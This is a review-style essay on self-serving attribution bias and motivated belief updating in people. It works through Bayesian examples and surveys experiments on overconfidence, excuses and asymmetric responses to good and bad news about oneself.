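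Some of this distrust is reasonable. Because she started out fairly confident, a critical verdict is a sign that the coach may be guessing, and her trust in him should drop from 50% to 43%. To detect the wish's effect, a researcher has to remove this reason for distrust. Thaler did so by using messages that, by participants' own estimates, were equally likely to come from a truthful source or a lying one.

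The wish can also affect which explanation a person adopts. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) distinguishes people who average over the possible explanations from people who pick the one that best fits what they saw. An investor might think her method is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the market equally likely to be normal or in a craze. In a normal market, sound methods lose in 30% of years and unsound ones in 60%. In a craze, sound methods lose in 58% and unsound ones in 30%.

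After a losing year, the normal market fits slightly better than the craze, since a loss was 45% likely in a normal market and 44% likely in a craze. If she picks the better fit, she is only 33% confident that her method is sound. But if her wish increases the weight of the cases in which her method is sound by a tenth, the craze fits slightly better, and switching to it raises her confidence to 68%. The same wish would raise the confidence of someone who averages over both explanations only from 49% to 52%. In Qiao's laboratory test, too, a wish moved people who picked the best fit by about 8 percentage points and hardly moved those who averaged.

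### The trader who takes too much credit

The debater's wish acts when she loses. In the best-known economic model of self-serving attribution, the bias acts on successes. Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, imagine a trader who doesn't know his own ability and has to infer it from his results. An able trader succeeds with probability H and a less able one with the lower probability L. The trader revises the odds that he is able as follows:

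after a success: new odds = old odds × (H / L) × γ

after a failure: new odds = old odds × (1 − H) / (1 − L)

If γ (gamma) is 1, this is Bayes' rule. If γ is above 1, he takes too much credit for his successes but still reads his failures correctly.

Suppose H is 60%, L is 40% and γ is 1.1. The trader starts 50% confident that he is able. In fact he isn't, and he succeeds in exactly four of every ten trades.

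| Trades | Confidence that he is able, unbiased | Confidence that he is able, with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 39% |
| 20 | 16% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | under 1% | 1% |

The gap between the two columns is wider after twenty trades than after ten, and it has almost closed after a hundred. Gervais and Odean predict this pattern for a typical career. A trader starts with no successes to exaggerate, so his overconfidence grows in the early years as he accumulates them. It then shrinks as he comes to know his ability, because he has had too many failures to explain away.

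With these success rates, he recovers only if the bias is moderate, with γ below about 1.22. At 1.3, the extra credit he takes for four successes outweighs six failures, and after a hundred trades he would be 92% sure that he was able. *Learning fast or slow*, a study of day traders, found that the vast majority were unprofitable and that many persisted despite long experience of losses. A strong bias could explain their persistence, but some may simply enjoy trading.

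Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025) later argued in *Disposed to Be Overconfident* that investors can become overconfident without exaggerating any single success, because they judge their ability by the gains and losses on shares they have sold and neglect the rest of their portfolio. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which is called the disposition effect. An investor with five winners and five losers who sells four winners and one loser will see four successes in five sales. Under the unbiased version of the rule above, that record would raise the investor's confidence from 50% to 77%, while counting all ten shares would leave it at 50%. Among customers of a Dutch bank, and in experiments, people who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their ability to invest, according to Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026). In the experiments, they also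 went on to take more risk.

### Why would anyone reason this way?

None of these rules explains why people have the bias even though overconfidence can harm them. Bénabou and Tirole list three possible benefits of a good opinion of oneself: it may be pleasant in itself, sustain effort, and help to convince other people.

One theory treats beliefs partly as things people enjoy in themselves. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things, and they weigh this pleasure against the worse decisions that optimism causes. They find that a small bias usually brings a clear gain in pleasure and does very little harm, because a slight mistake near the best decision hardly matters. If each point of optimism brings 10 units of pleasure, and the loss from bad decisions is the square of the number of points, one point brings 10 units of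 pleasure and a loss of 1. The best amount of bias is five points, and beyond ten the loss exceeds the pleasure.

Drobner and Goerg (2021), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, apply the same idea to feedback about an intelligence test. In their model, a person's belief exceeds the Bayesian benchmark by α / (M + 2β), where α is the pleasure of a confident belief, M is the payment for accuracy and β is the mental effort of distorting the evidence. The bias should therefore grow when the test matters more to people and shrink when accuracy pays better. They tested the first prediction by giving some participants an article in favour of intelligence tests and others an article against them. Those who read the favourable article drew more optimistic conclusions from their feedback. Participants who received more bad news also rated the test as less important afterwards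 and said they had tried less hard, which lets people keep a good opinion of themselves even when they accept the result.

The second prediction has less support. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns. Participants were worse at recognising patterns that meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. The effect was larger when the patterns were ambiguous, but higher pay for accuracy reduced it only when extra effort could make the patterns clearer. The effect disappeared when the patterns signalled gains. People may therefore be avoiding fear more than enjoying hope, which fits a theory of excuses, since excuses are about bad news.

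Bénabou and Tirole favour the theory that confidence sustains effort. Suppose a task takes effort worth 30 and brings a prize worth 100 if it succeeds. Someone planning ahead would want to attempt it if her chance of success was above 30%. But when the time comes, the effort is immediate and the prize is still distant. If she then counts the prize at half its value, she will attempt the task only if she thinks her chance is above 60%. With a true chance of 45%, she would give up on a task she had sensibly planned to do if she judged her chance accurately, but an inflated belief of 65% would lead her to attempt it.

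The same belief would lead someone with a 20% chance to waste her effort, which is the main drawback in this theory. Bénabou and Tirole add that a person who knows she tends to push bad news out of mind can't fully trust the good news she remembers, so she may lack confidence even when she deserves it. They conclude that self-deception can help when tasks are very hard and willpower is weak, but does harm when tasks are only moderately hard and willpower is fairly good.

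This theory, unlike the others, predicts that people will sometimes want to think less of their ability. A student who only has to pass an exam may stop working if she thinks she is very able. To keep herself studying, she would want to doubt her ability, and would attribute her earlier good grades to luck or easy questions. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism. In Thaler's formula, her motive term would be negative. Bénabou and Tirole propose comparing tasks where ability makes effort more worthwhile with tasks where it makes effort less necessary. They acknowledge that pessimism alone would not confirm the theory, because people may also lower their expectations to avoid disappointment.

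The theory also assumes that confidence makes people work harder. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, tested this with a computer task that participants could stop whenever they liked. Those who believed they were more productive worked harder, including those who were wrong about it. When the experimenters told randomly chosen participants how productive they had been, the overconfident ones lowered their opinion of themselves and then did less work. So overconfidence can make people work harder, though the experiment does not show that people become overconfident for that purpose.

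The persuasion theory goes back to the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more convincingly. The drawback is that they carry the false belief into decisions where nobody needs convincing. If he was right, expecting to have to persuade someone should make people more confident, even in their private judgments. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing others that they had done well. Asked privately and paid for accuracy, those told about the €15 put their chance of being in the top half of their group at 62%, against 58% for the rest. The difference was no longer statistically significant when one unusual participant was excluded, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger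 difference, 61% against 54%.

Confidence also helped them persuade. Each extra point of confidence that came from lucky feedback raised the listeners' estimate by about a third of a point. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected a larger benefit when listeners had first taken a short lesson in spotting lies, since Trivers thought sincere confidence was hard to fake, but they found no significant benefit in that case. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated themselves more when they expected to persuade others, and then looked for information in ways that made good news more likely.

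The three theories can all be true, and Bénabou and Tirole treat them as complementary, but they fit different excuses. After five losses, the debater with the wish is 95% sure that her method is good, yet her beliefs imply only a 32% chance of winning the next round before the same panel, compared with 31% for an unbiased debater. Blaming a panel that she will face again makes her think better of herself but gives her almost no more reason to keep trying, so the effort theory does not easily explain it. That theory fits better when people blame something temporary, such as a headache or one bad judge. If people blame lasting conditions just as readily, even with no one to persuade, they probably do it because the belief is comforting.

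## Do people credit success to themselves and blame failure on circumstances?

When psychologists ask people to explain their results, they usually credit success to themselves and blame failure on circumstances. In a typical experiment, participants take a test, and the experimenter tells each of them, at random, that they did well or badly. The two groups therefore shouldn't differ in ability. Participants then rate how much their ability, their effort, the difficulty of the test and luck contributed to the result. Those told they did well tend to credit ability and effort, while those told they did badly are less willing to blame a lack of either. Psychologists mostly agree that people answer this way, but they argued for decades about whether people do so because of what they want to believe.

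### Expecting to succeed

In 1975 the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed the research in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* and found little evidence that a wish to think well of themselves shapes how people explain their results. Participants did take credit for success, but hardly any studies showed them avoiding blame for failure. Miller and Ross thought ordinary reasoning could explain why participants took credit, because people mostly expect to succeed at what they try.

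According to Shepperd and colleagues, a person who succeeds as expected doesn't look for a cause, because she already has one in the ability or effort that made her expect success. If she fails, she does look for a cause, but she is unlikely to decide that she lacks the ability she was counting on.

Suppose two students fail the same exam. Beforehand, each thought there was a 10% chance that the exam would be unfair. Both believe that an able student fails a fair exam 10% of the time and an unfair one 60% of the time. For a weak student, they believe the figures are 60% and 80%. The first student was 90% sure she was able, the second only 10% sure. By Bayes' rule, the first should put the chance that the exam was unfair at 31%, and the second at 14%. If the first student had passed, her estimate should have fallen to 5%. So she would become more suspicious of the exam after failing and less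 suspicious after passing, even if she didn't care how she did.

In some early experiments, men showed the self-serving pattern more often than women, and expectations of success seem to explain why. The tasks included dart games, at which men probably expected to do better. Shepperd and colleagues report that women showed the stronger pattern when researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel.

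Miller and Ross's other explanation was covariation, the way two things rise and fall together. If a teacher changes her lessons and a pupil's marks climb, she has some reason to think her teaching made the difference. If the marks stay low whatever she tries, her teaching seems not to matter, so she will look for the cause in the pupil. She may be wrong, but she can make this mistake without wanting to take credit or avoid blame.

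### How large is the pattern?

In the largest review, *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 503 results from 266 studies. They measured how much more readily people attribute good events than bad ones to internal, lasting and wide-ranging causes. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 83% of ratings for good events are above the average rating for bad ones. Nearly all samples showed some difference, but its size varied widely.

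| Sample | Standardized difference |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.05 |
| Other Western | 0.70 |
| Asian | 0.30 |
| No psychological disorder | 1.28 |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.55 |
| Anxiety | 0.46 |
| Depression | 0.21 |

Children and older adults showed the largest differences of any age group.

These figures measure how differently people explain good and bad events, not how far they go beyond the evidence. Someone who mostly does things she is good at will cause more of her successes than of her failures, and she would get a high score for describing this accurately.

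The differences between groups don't settle what causes the pattern either. Shepperd and colleagues take the cultural gap as a sign of motive, because self-esteem depends more on personal achievement in Western countries. *In search of East Asian self-enhancement* (Heine and Hamamura, 2007) found an even wider gap across 91 comparisons that used many measures of self-flattery. The average was 0.87 for Westerners, 0.52 for Asian Americans and almost zero for East Asians. But people from a culture that values modesty might also expect less of themselves, or be less willing to boast to a researcher. Some research finds that people in Eastern cultures are more inclined to credit their group with its successes and blame its failures on outside causes.

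The results for depression are similarly ambiguous. A depressed person may have lost the urge to protect his self-esteem, or he may expect to fail. The average of 0.21 suggests that most samples of depressed people show a weak form of the usual pattern, although psychologists often write that depressed people reverse it, blaming themselves for failure and crediting luck for success.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory in sport, where people care about the results. Allen, Robson and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context*, combined 69 studies of 10,515 athletes. The standardized difference between how athletes explained success and failure was 0.62 for personal results and 0.63 for team results. Athletes also claimed more of the responsibility for their team's successes than for its failures, but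 this difference was only 0.28 and was based on four results. The reviewers found some publication bias, meaning that studies were more likely to be published if they found the pattern, so the true averages are probably somewhat lower.

Expectations can explain these results only if too many athletes expect to win. Every match has a winner and a loser, so if athletes judged their chances accurately, the favourites who lost and looked for an outside cause would be balanced by underdogs who won and did the same. The ratings can also differ when winners and losers correctly agree on the cause. When the better team wins, the winners can say "we were better", which counts as an internal cause, and the losers can say "they were better", which counts as an external one.

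An earlier review of sport, Mullen and Riordan's *Self-Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings* (1988), looked at each cause separately and found a moderate difference for ability but only small ones for effort, luck and task difficulty. So athletes seem more inclined to credit a win to ability than to blame a loss on bad luck, which fits Miller and Ross's impression that the evidence for credit-taking was stronger than the evidence for excuses.

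### A game with a right answer

In most of these studies, nobody knows how much luck contributed. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, designed a game in which the experimenters did know. Players hit cartoon moles that popped out of holes on a touchscreen and vanished within 800 milliseconds. After each hit, the screen showed a good or bad result. In skill periods, the result was good if the player's finger had landed close enough to the mole's centre. In random periods, good and bad results were equally likely wherever the finger landed. Periods lasted about 28 rounds on average, and players were not told when a new one began. After every result, they said which kind of period they thought they were in and how confident they were.

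Sixty-six people played 560 rounds each and correctly identified whether they were in a skill period or a random period 65% of the time on average. The researchers dropped 15 players who did no better than chance or who gave almost the same answer throughout, leaving 51. These players said "skill" more often after a good result than after a bad one. They therefore tended to mistake skill periods for random ones when they did badly, and random periods for skill ones when they did well.

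Some of this could be fair inference. Okamoto and colleagues tried to make good results equally common in skill and random periods by fitting the target zone to each player's earlier accuracy. But 56% of results were good in skill periods and 50% in random ones, so a good result was slight evidence of a skill period. An unbiased observer who started undecided and saw only the result should be 53% confident of a skill period after a good result and 47% confident after a bad one. Players had to pick one answer, though. If this observer always picked the likelier answer, they would say "skill" after every good result and "random" after every bad one, and would look extremely self-serving.

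Players did have more information, because they had some idea where their finger had landed. A bad result after a central hit can happen only in a random period, and the same is true of a good result after a hit near the edge. The researchers simulated players who knew the true size of the target zone and treated good and bad results alike. These simulated players worked from the real players' hits and results, so they faced the same imbalance, but *Blaming luck, claiming skill* reports that they identified the periods accurately and without bias. Real players are also unlikely to have noticed the imbalance, because they learned the true period only during 80 practice rounds, which are too few to reveal a difference of six percentage points. The imbalance therefore probably explains little of the pattern.

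A player's opinion of her own aim matters more. If she thinks that 70% of her hits are good enough, she should be 58% confident of a skill period after a good result and only 38% confident after a bad one. To estimate what players believed, Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model called an accumulator, which keeps a running total of surprises:

new total = γ × old total + α × surprise

Surprise is 1 if the result doesn't match where the player thinks she hit, and 0 if it does. The model adds up her surprises, using α (alpha) as the weight of a new one and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, to make old ones fade. The higher the total, the more likely she is to answer "random". A constant, β (beta), shifts her answer towards or away from "random", and both α and β can differ between good and bad results. The model also estimates how far from the centre she thinks a hit can land and still be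 good enough.

On average, this distance was almost twice the true one. A player who overestimates her aim this much will think that a hit just outside the true zone was central. She is surprised if that hit brings a bad result in a skill period, and blames chance, but a good result in a random period doesn't surprise her, so she keeps believing in her skill. Her mistake about her aim produces both halves of the self-serving pattern, even if she gives good and bad news the same weight.

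The inflated distance also explained players' answers better than any difference in how they treated good and bad results. Fixing the distance at its true value worsened the model's fit by about 62 points on a standard scale, compared with 38 points for using a single β and 19 for a single α. Players leaned toward "skill" after good results, but they also treated a surprising good result as stronger evidence of a random period than a surprising bad one, which made them less self-serving.

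The estimated distance is hard to take literally. If a player's hits scatter around the centre in a bell-shaped pattern, doubling the distance means she thinks about 94% of her hits are good enough, when only about half are. Few people would believe that after 80 rounds of practice with the answers. Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate could reflect beliefs about how hard the task was, but they think this is less likely because of the practice. The payment scheme may also have affected the answers. Players heard that they would earn a point whenever they named the period correctly and got a good result, so as far as they knew, a correct answer after a bad result earned them nothing.

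Players were more confident after good results than after bad ones. After bad results, they were more confident in random periods than in skill periods, and Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the bias makes people overconfident when they blame chance. Part of that difference is reasonable, because players were more often right about random periods after a bad result, and because a single clear mismatch proves that a period is random, while matches can never prove that it depends on skill. The study's better evidence of overconfidence is that, after bad results in skill periods, players' confidence was an unusually poor guide to whether they were right.

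The experiment supports Miller and Ross's explanation more than one based on wishes, since an expectation produces most of the pattern. But the expectation was false, and the experiment can't show where it came from, which may partly be earlier excuses. Zamfir and Dayan (2022), in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, had people play a difficult game of skill and repeatedly asked them how skilled they were and what caused their results. As players' opinion of their skill rose, they took more credit for wins and less blame for losses. They also changed that opinion more when they thought a result was their own doing.

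### Evidence that wishes matter

If wishes play a part, people should be more self-serving when a result matters more to them. Miller found this in 1976, a year after his review with Ross. According to Shepperd and colleagues, his participants explained their results in a more self-serving way when he described the test as well established than when he called it new and unproven. A well-established test is harder to blame for a bad result, so reasoning alone should have led people who did badly to blame it less.

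This is good evidence that people's wishes affect how they explain success and failure, but making a test important can change more than their wishes. Anderson and Slusher (1986), in *Relocating Motivational Effects*, argued from three experiments that a common way of making a task matter also changes which knowledge people use to explain their results. A student told that a test is important might think of other important tests she has passed. She would then have a new reason to expect success as well as a stronger wish for it.

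Stephan and Gollwitzer (1981), in *Affect as a Mediator of Attributional Egotism*, tried to change people's feelings about a result. They told 84 male students that they had done very well or rather badly at matching patterns, a task that had no right answers. A fake monitor then showed each student that his body was reacting strongly to the news or hardly at all. Students told they had done well took more credit when the monitor showed a strong reaction. Their combined rating for ability and effort averaged 6.4 out of 10, compared with 4.8 when it showed little reaction. Among students told they had done badly, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

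In their second experiment, 68 students took a reasoning test and, before hearing their results, swallowed a capsule of baking soda that they believed was a drug. The researchers told some students who were about to get good news that the drug would briefly make them feel pleasant and excited, and some who were about to get bad news that it would briefly make them feel depressed and anxious. These students could attribute their feelings to the drug. They blamed luck and the difficulty of the test less for a failure than other students did, and gave those factors more credit for a success.

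A pill's supposed side effects would not obviously change how much people expect to succeed or want to impress the experimenter. The first experiment is easier to explain without a wish, because students may have taken a still needle as a sign that the task was trivial. The evidence is also patchy, since the manipulation changed only the ratings of ability and effort in the first experiment, and mainly those of luck and difficulty in the second. Stephan and Gollwitzer describe the support for their theory as tentative.

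Power seems to strengthen the pattern. *Power increases the self-serving bias in the attribution of collective successes* (Lammers and Burgmer, 2018) reports three studies in which people who felt powerful were more inclined than people who felt powerless to attribute a group's successes to causes inside the group and its failures to causes outside it. Powerful people often have more influence over results, but that would justify accepting more blame as well as more credit. They may also expect more success, so these studies also don't separate the effect of what people wish were true from the effect of what they expect.

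The third study separated power over others from control over one's own life. People who lacked personal control were less inclined to blame outside causes for failure. Lammers and Burgmer suggest that doing so would have made them feel even more helpless. If so, excuses mainly comfort people who otherwise feel in charge, and people who don't may prefer to think they made a mistake they can avoid next time.

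### Do people believe their excuses?

All these studies depend on what participants say, and an audience often makes people more modest. Shepperd and colleagues describe research in Japan in which people were less self-serving in public than in private. In other experiments, socially anxious people took more responsibility for failure and less credit for success than others did, especially when they expected experts to evaluate them. Claiming credit is risky for someone who fears an audience will challenge the claim.

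A better test of whether people believe an excuse is whether it affects what they think next. Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, asked students to estimate quantities such as the heights of houses and the weights of animals. Before each question, the students predicted how well they would do compared with others, and afterwards they received an invented score. For some kinds of question, the researchers told them that the computer might alter the score, and asked them each time whether they thought it had.

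The 64 students in the analysis changed their predictions less after scores that they attributed to the computer. Their explanations were therefore consistent with their later opinion of their ability, as one would expect if they believed those explanations. But the children in the gold-mine game did not use their explanations in this way.

Mayer and her co-authors did not choose which scores the students blamed on the computer, so the study can't show that students blamed the computer before deciding to ignore a bad score. They might have decided to ignore the score first and then blamed the computer to justify it. Students with lower self-esteem also showed less of the self-serving pattern, but like depressed people, they may have had lower expectations, weaker wishes or both.

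### Why ratings could not settle the dispute

In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that experiments on attribution could not show whether people's explanations came from wishes or ordinary reasoning. According to Kunda, they reasoned that theorists on either side could account for any result. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski later said that Tetlock and Levi thought nobody could win the debate, while Kunda concluded that her side had won.

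Both sides could adjust their explanations to fit the results. Those who favour ordinary reasoning can assume that participants had whatever expectations would produce their answers, because few experiments measured those expectations precisely. Those who favour motives can propose a second motive when the first doesn't fit. For example, participants who explain their success modestly may want to seem modest or to avoid later embarrassment. Both sides also cite the same 1978 experiment, which compared men and women on tasks that suited one sex or the other. Stephan, who co-wrote it, cites it with Gollwitzer to show that people are self-serving when a task matters to them, while Shepperd and colleagues cite it to show that people are self-serving when they expect to do well. Both readings fit because people often care about the tasks they expect to do well at.

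Ratings made the problem worse because they have no correct value. If a student rates luck at 3 out of 5 after failing an exam, nobody can say she should have rated it at 2.

Shepperd and colleagues now call the choice between wishes and reasoning a false dichotomy, since the two often work together. They also argue that some reasoning is hard to explain without a wish. People who hear good news about themselves seem to ask "Can I believe this?", while people who hear bad news seem to ask "Must I believe this?", which is a much stricter test. Prior beliefs can also be a reason for using two standards, although Shepperd and colleagues can think of no other reason than motivation. The student who was 90% sure of her ability already has good reason to think herself able, so she should demand stronger evidence before deciding that she is weak than before deciding that she is able. After failing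 one exam, she should still be 69% sure that she is able.

Her two standards would be unreasonable only if they differed by more than her earlier beliefs justified, and ratings alone can't show whether they did.

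## Do people learn less from bad news about themselves?

Some experiments find that people learn less from bad news about themselves than from good news, others find no difference, and a few find the opposite. The economists who ran most of these experiments asked participants for probabilities instead of ratings, because Bayes' rule gives a correct probability to compare the answers with. They also left only the participants' own performance uncertain, so participants had no referee or market to blame.

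### The standard experiment

A participant takes a test, often an intelligence test, and states the probability that she scored in the top half of her group. She then receives a signal that she knows is sometimes wrong about whether she did, and states the probability again. In Drobner and Goerg's version, one of three messengers delivers the signal. Participants know that two of the messengers always tell the truth and the third always lies, but not which one they have met.

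Experimenters usually pay for honest answers with a bet. Suppose a participant says there is a 60% chance that she is in the top half. The computer draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is 60 or more, she gets a lottery with that percentage chance of a prize. If it is lower, she wins the same prize only if she is in the top half. If she believed 60% but said 80%, she would have a lower chance of winning whenever the number fell between 60 and 80. At 70, for example, her chance would be 60% instead of 70%.

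A signal that is right two-thirds of the time has a likelihood ratio of 2, so good news doubles her odds and bad news halves them. From 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, she should rise to 75% or fall to 43%. Researchers compare people with this benchmark by estimating how much weight they give to each kind of news:

log-odds after good news = δ × log-odds before + G × log(likelihood ratio)

log-odds after bad news = δ × log-odds before − B × log(likelihood ratio)

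Under Bayes' rule, G, B and δ (delta) all equal 1. If G is larger than B, people update asymmetrically. If G and B are both below 1, people update too little, which psychologists call conservatism. A δ below 1 means people treat their earlier belief as if it had been closer to 50%.

The table shows three people who start at 60%, each with a δ of 1. One follows Bayes' rule, one gives all news a weight of 0.6, and one gives good news a weight of 0.8 and bad news a weight of 0.4.

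| News received | Bayes' rule | Too little updating | Asymmetric updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good signal | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| One bad signal | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| Three good and three bad | 60% | 60% | 78% |
| Four bad signals | 9% | 22% | 33% |

Someone who responds too little to all news, good or bad, is easy to confuse with someone who responds less to bad news than to good. After bad news alone, both think too highly of themselves. Balanced news distinguishes them, because it makes the second person more confident but leaves the first person's opinion where it started.

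### Conflicting results

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) found that participants gave good news about their intelligence test scores substantially more weight than bad news, and changed their beliefs too little overall. Both biases were much weaker when the news was about a robot.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people news about their intelligence and their looks. After good news, people updated their beliefs fairly close to the way Bayes' rule prescribes. After bad news, their answers were much less predictable and depended too little on the strength of the evidence, and they became averse to learning more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, points out that the study found the asymmetry for looks but not for intelligence. The study is nonetheless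 often cited as evidence of asymmetry in general.

In the same year, the economist Seda Ertac found the reverse. According to Drobner (2025), in *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, Ertac's participants gave too much weight to bad news about their performance and became too pessimistic, unless they started out very confident.

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, also found that people gave more weight to bad news than to good, but he doubts that self-esteem explains this. He asked 326 people in New York about four events. One was how well they had done in a quiz compared with others, one depended on their estimates of past temperatures, and two depended on rolls of dice. For each event they received three signals that were right two-thirds of the time. They showed similar asymmetry about their own quiz scores and about the dice, which have no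 bearing on self-esteem. They showed less asymmetry about someone else's quiz score, so a comparison of only the two quiz cases might have suggested that self-esteem was the cause. The asymmetry was stronger in people who had received more negative signals, which Coutts considers a new form of confirmation bias.

In *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) gave 297 students in Denmark three tests, each followed by six signals that were right 70% of the time. The students gave good news a weight of 0.36 and bad news a weight of 0.25. When the researchers dropped every test on which a student had moved in the wrong direction, for instance by becoming more confident after bad news, both weights were 0.40. With that weight, a student who starts at 50% moves to only 58% after good news, instead of the correct 70%. The students therefore updated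 too little, and the asymmetry between good and bad news came entirely from answers that moved in the wrong direction.

Leaving out wrong-way answers is justified if they are all just slips, but it may remove some of the most motivated answers along with the careless ones. Wrong-way answers were about twice as common after bad news as after good, and, as the debater's example showed, a strong enough wish can make someone more confident after bad news.

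Drobner lists nine economic experiments on news about oneself. Two found that people gave more weight to good news, two found that they gave more weight to bad news, and five found no general difference in the short run. But fourteen of fifteen studies in psychology and neuroscience found that people gave more weight to good news. In most of these studies, people estimate their own chance of a misfortune such as a serious illness, hear how common it is among people like them, and estimate again. They tend to revise their estimates more when the figure is better than they expected than when it is worse.

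The average risk is a signal of unknown accuracy about any one person's risk, so it is unclear how much it should change her estimate. A non-smoker who puts her own chance of lung cancer at 1% may already know that the average is 5%. Hearing the average should then not change her mind, but an experimenter who compares it only with her own estimate will count it as bad news that she ignored. Critics objected to the method in 2016, and other researchers replied a year later that the pattern survived their checks. The economic experiments use signals of known accuracy, so they are a better test of whether people depart from Bayes' rule, though people may care less about a laboratory test than about their health.

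### Money, the state of the world and self-image

If people simply believe what they want to be true, they should also respond more to good news about money than to bad. Barron tested this with 222 people in London and Berlin. A computer chose one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. Participants knew beforehand how likely each urn was to be chosen, and they saw five draws from the chosen one. Some would receive £10 if it was the mostly blue urn and 10p otherwise, while others would receive 10p either way.

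In one version of the experiment, participants with £10 at stake gave good news a weight of 1.02 and bad news a weight of 1.12. In another, the weights were 1.14 and 1.11. None of these differed significantly from 1, and neither version showed a significant asymmetry between good and bad news. Coutts offered some participants a larger stake, $80, and also found no sign that a financial stake mattered. Both experiments offered only gains, however. In the experiments with electric shocks and losses, wishful thinking appeared when people had something to fear but not when they could only gain.

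News about the world can be pleasant without bringing any personal benefit. Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, asked more than 1,500 people questions such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Each person gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that their guess was too high or too low, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. As in his other experiments, neither message gave them any reason to trust or doubt the source.

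Thaler's participants trusted good news 0.2 percentage points less than bad news (standard error 0.7). They trusted news 5.3 points more when it suited their political party, and 8.5 points more when it told them they had performed better than they expected. The estimate for good news was precise enough to rule out an effect a third as large as either of those. In a separate survey, most people expected good news of this kind to make others happier but did not expect it to bias them.

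This counts against the idea that people distort evidence whenever a conclusion would be pleasant. If people make excuses for comfort, the comfort seems to come from thinking well of themselves or their side. Thaler prefers theories in which beliefs serve a purpose, such as supporting self-image or persuading others. His results fit those theories, but they also fit one in which people enjoy thinking well of themselves for its own sake and care much less about distant facts.

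Comparisons between topics can mislead because people may also know more about one topic or start with different beliefs about it. Drobner and Goerg avoided this problem by using a single test and changing only how much it mattered, through the articles for and against intelligence tests. Their 419 participants in Munich stated their first beliefs about their scores and then read one of the articles. Those who read the favourable article gave good news a weight of 0.80 and bad news a weight of 0.48, while the others gave them weights of 0.64 and 0.62. The gap between the weights was larger in the first group, a statistically significant difference, and that group ended 4.8 percentage points more confident.

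This is the best evidence that self-image causes asymmetric updating, but the results for students who received one good signal and one bad one fit that explanation poorly. Asymmetry should show clearly in these students, and the estimated weights imply a gap of about 4 points between the groups. The observed gap was 0.6 points, although with 194 such students the true gap could be as large as 4. Most of the overall difference came from students with two good signals, among whom those who read the favourable article ended 8 points more confident. The article may have led people to give more weight to good news without doing much to help them dismiss bad news.

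Students played down the test after bad news most clearly when their final beliefs were more pessimistic than Bayes' rule would justify. Drobner and Goerg therefore suggest that students play down the test as a substitute for explaining the result away. But playing down the test may partly be a fair inference. A student who is doing well at university and learns that she probably did badly on the test has some evidence that the test does not predict success there.

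### Disputes about measurement

The payment scheme assumes that people care only about winning the prize. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* argues that some people also like to bet on themselves. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of being in the top half may prefer betting on that to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, and she will then report a higher probability than she believes.

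This kind of misreporting affects estimates of overconfidence more than estimates of asymmetry. Suppose a participant believes 50%, follows Bayes' rule exactly, and always reports a number 10 points too high. With signals that are right two-thirds of the time, she will report 60% before any news, then 77% after good news or 43% after bad. A researcher who treated these reports as her true beliefs would estimate weights of 1.13 for good news and 0.97 for bad. That would be an asymmetry where none exists, but a much smaller one than Drobner and Goerg found. Their participants' average starting belief that they were in the top half was 56%, though only half could be, and misreporting might explain all of that excess.

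Careless reports of the starting belief cause a different error. Barron first estimated δ at about 0.9, as if people partly forgot their earlier beliefs. When he corrected for these reporting errors by using the odds he had given participants, δ rose to about 0.99. Researchers who study beliefs about ability can't make this correction in the same way, because they don't know what each person should have believed at the start.

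Good and bad signals also need to be equally informative, or researchers must allow for the difference. Ertac's participants could be in one of three positions, and some signals told them for certain whether they were in a particular one. Suppose someone thinks she is equally likely to be in the top, middle or bottom third. News that she is in the top third removes all her uncertainty, while news that she is not leaves two possibilities. People might handle certainty better than probability, whether or not they like the news. Eil and Rao used ten possible positions, which makes their results hard to compare with Ertac's or with those from experiments that used two. But differences in signals can't explain all the disagreement, because experiments with only two possible positions also conflict, as Barron notes.

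People can give good news more weight than bad on average even if each person weighs both equally. For example, everyone in the top half might give all news a weight of 1, and everyone in the bottom half a weight of 0.5. If signals are right two-thirds of the time, two-thirds of the good news goes to the top half and two-thirds of the bad news to the bottom half. The average weight is then 0.83 for good news and 0.67 for bad. Drobner and Goerg checked for this problem by allowing the two halves to update differently, and their result held. Barron's urn experiment avoids the problem because the draws have nothing to do with a participant's ability.

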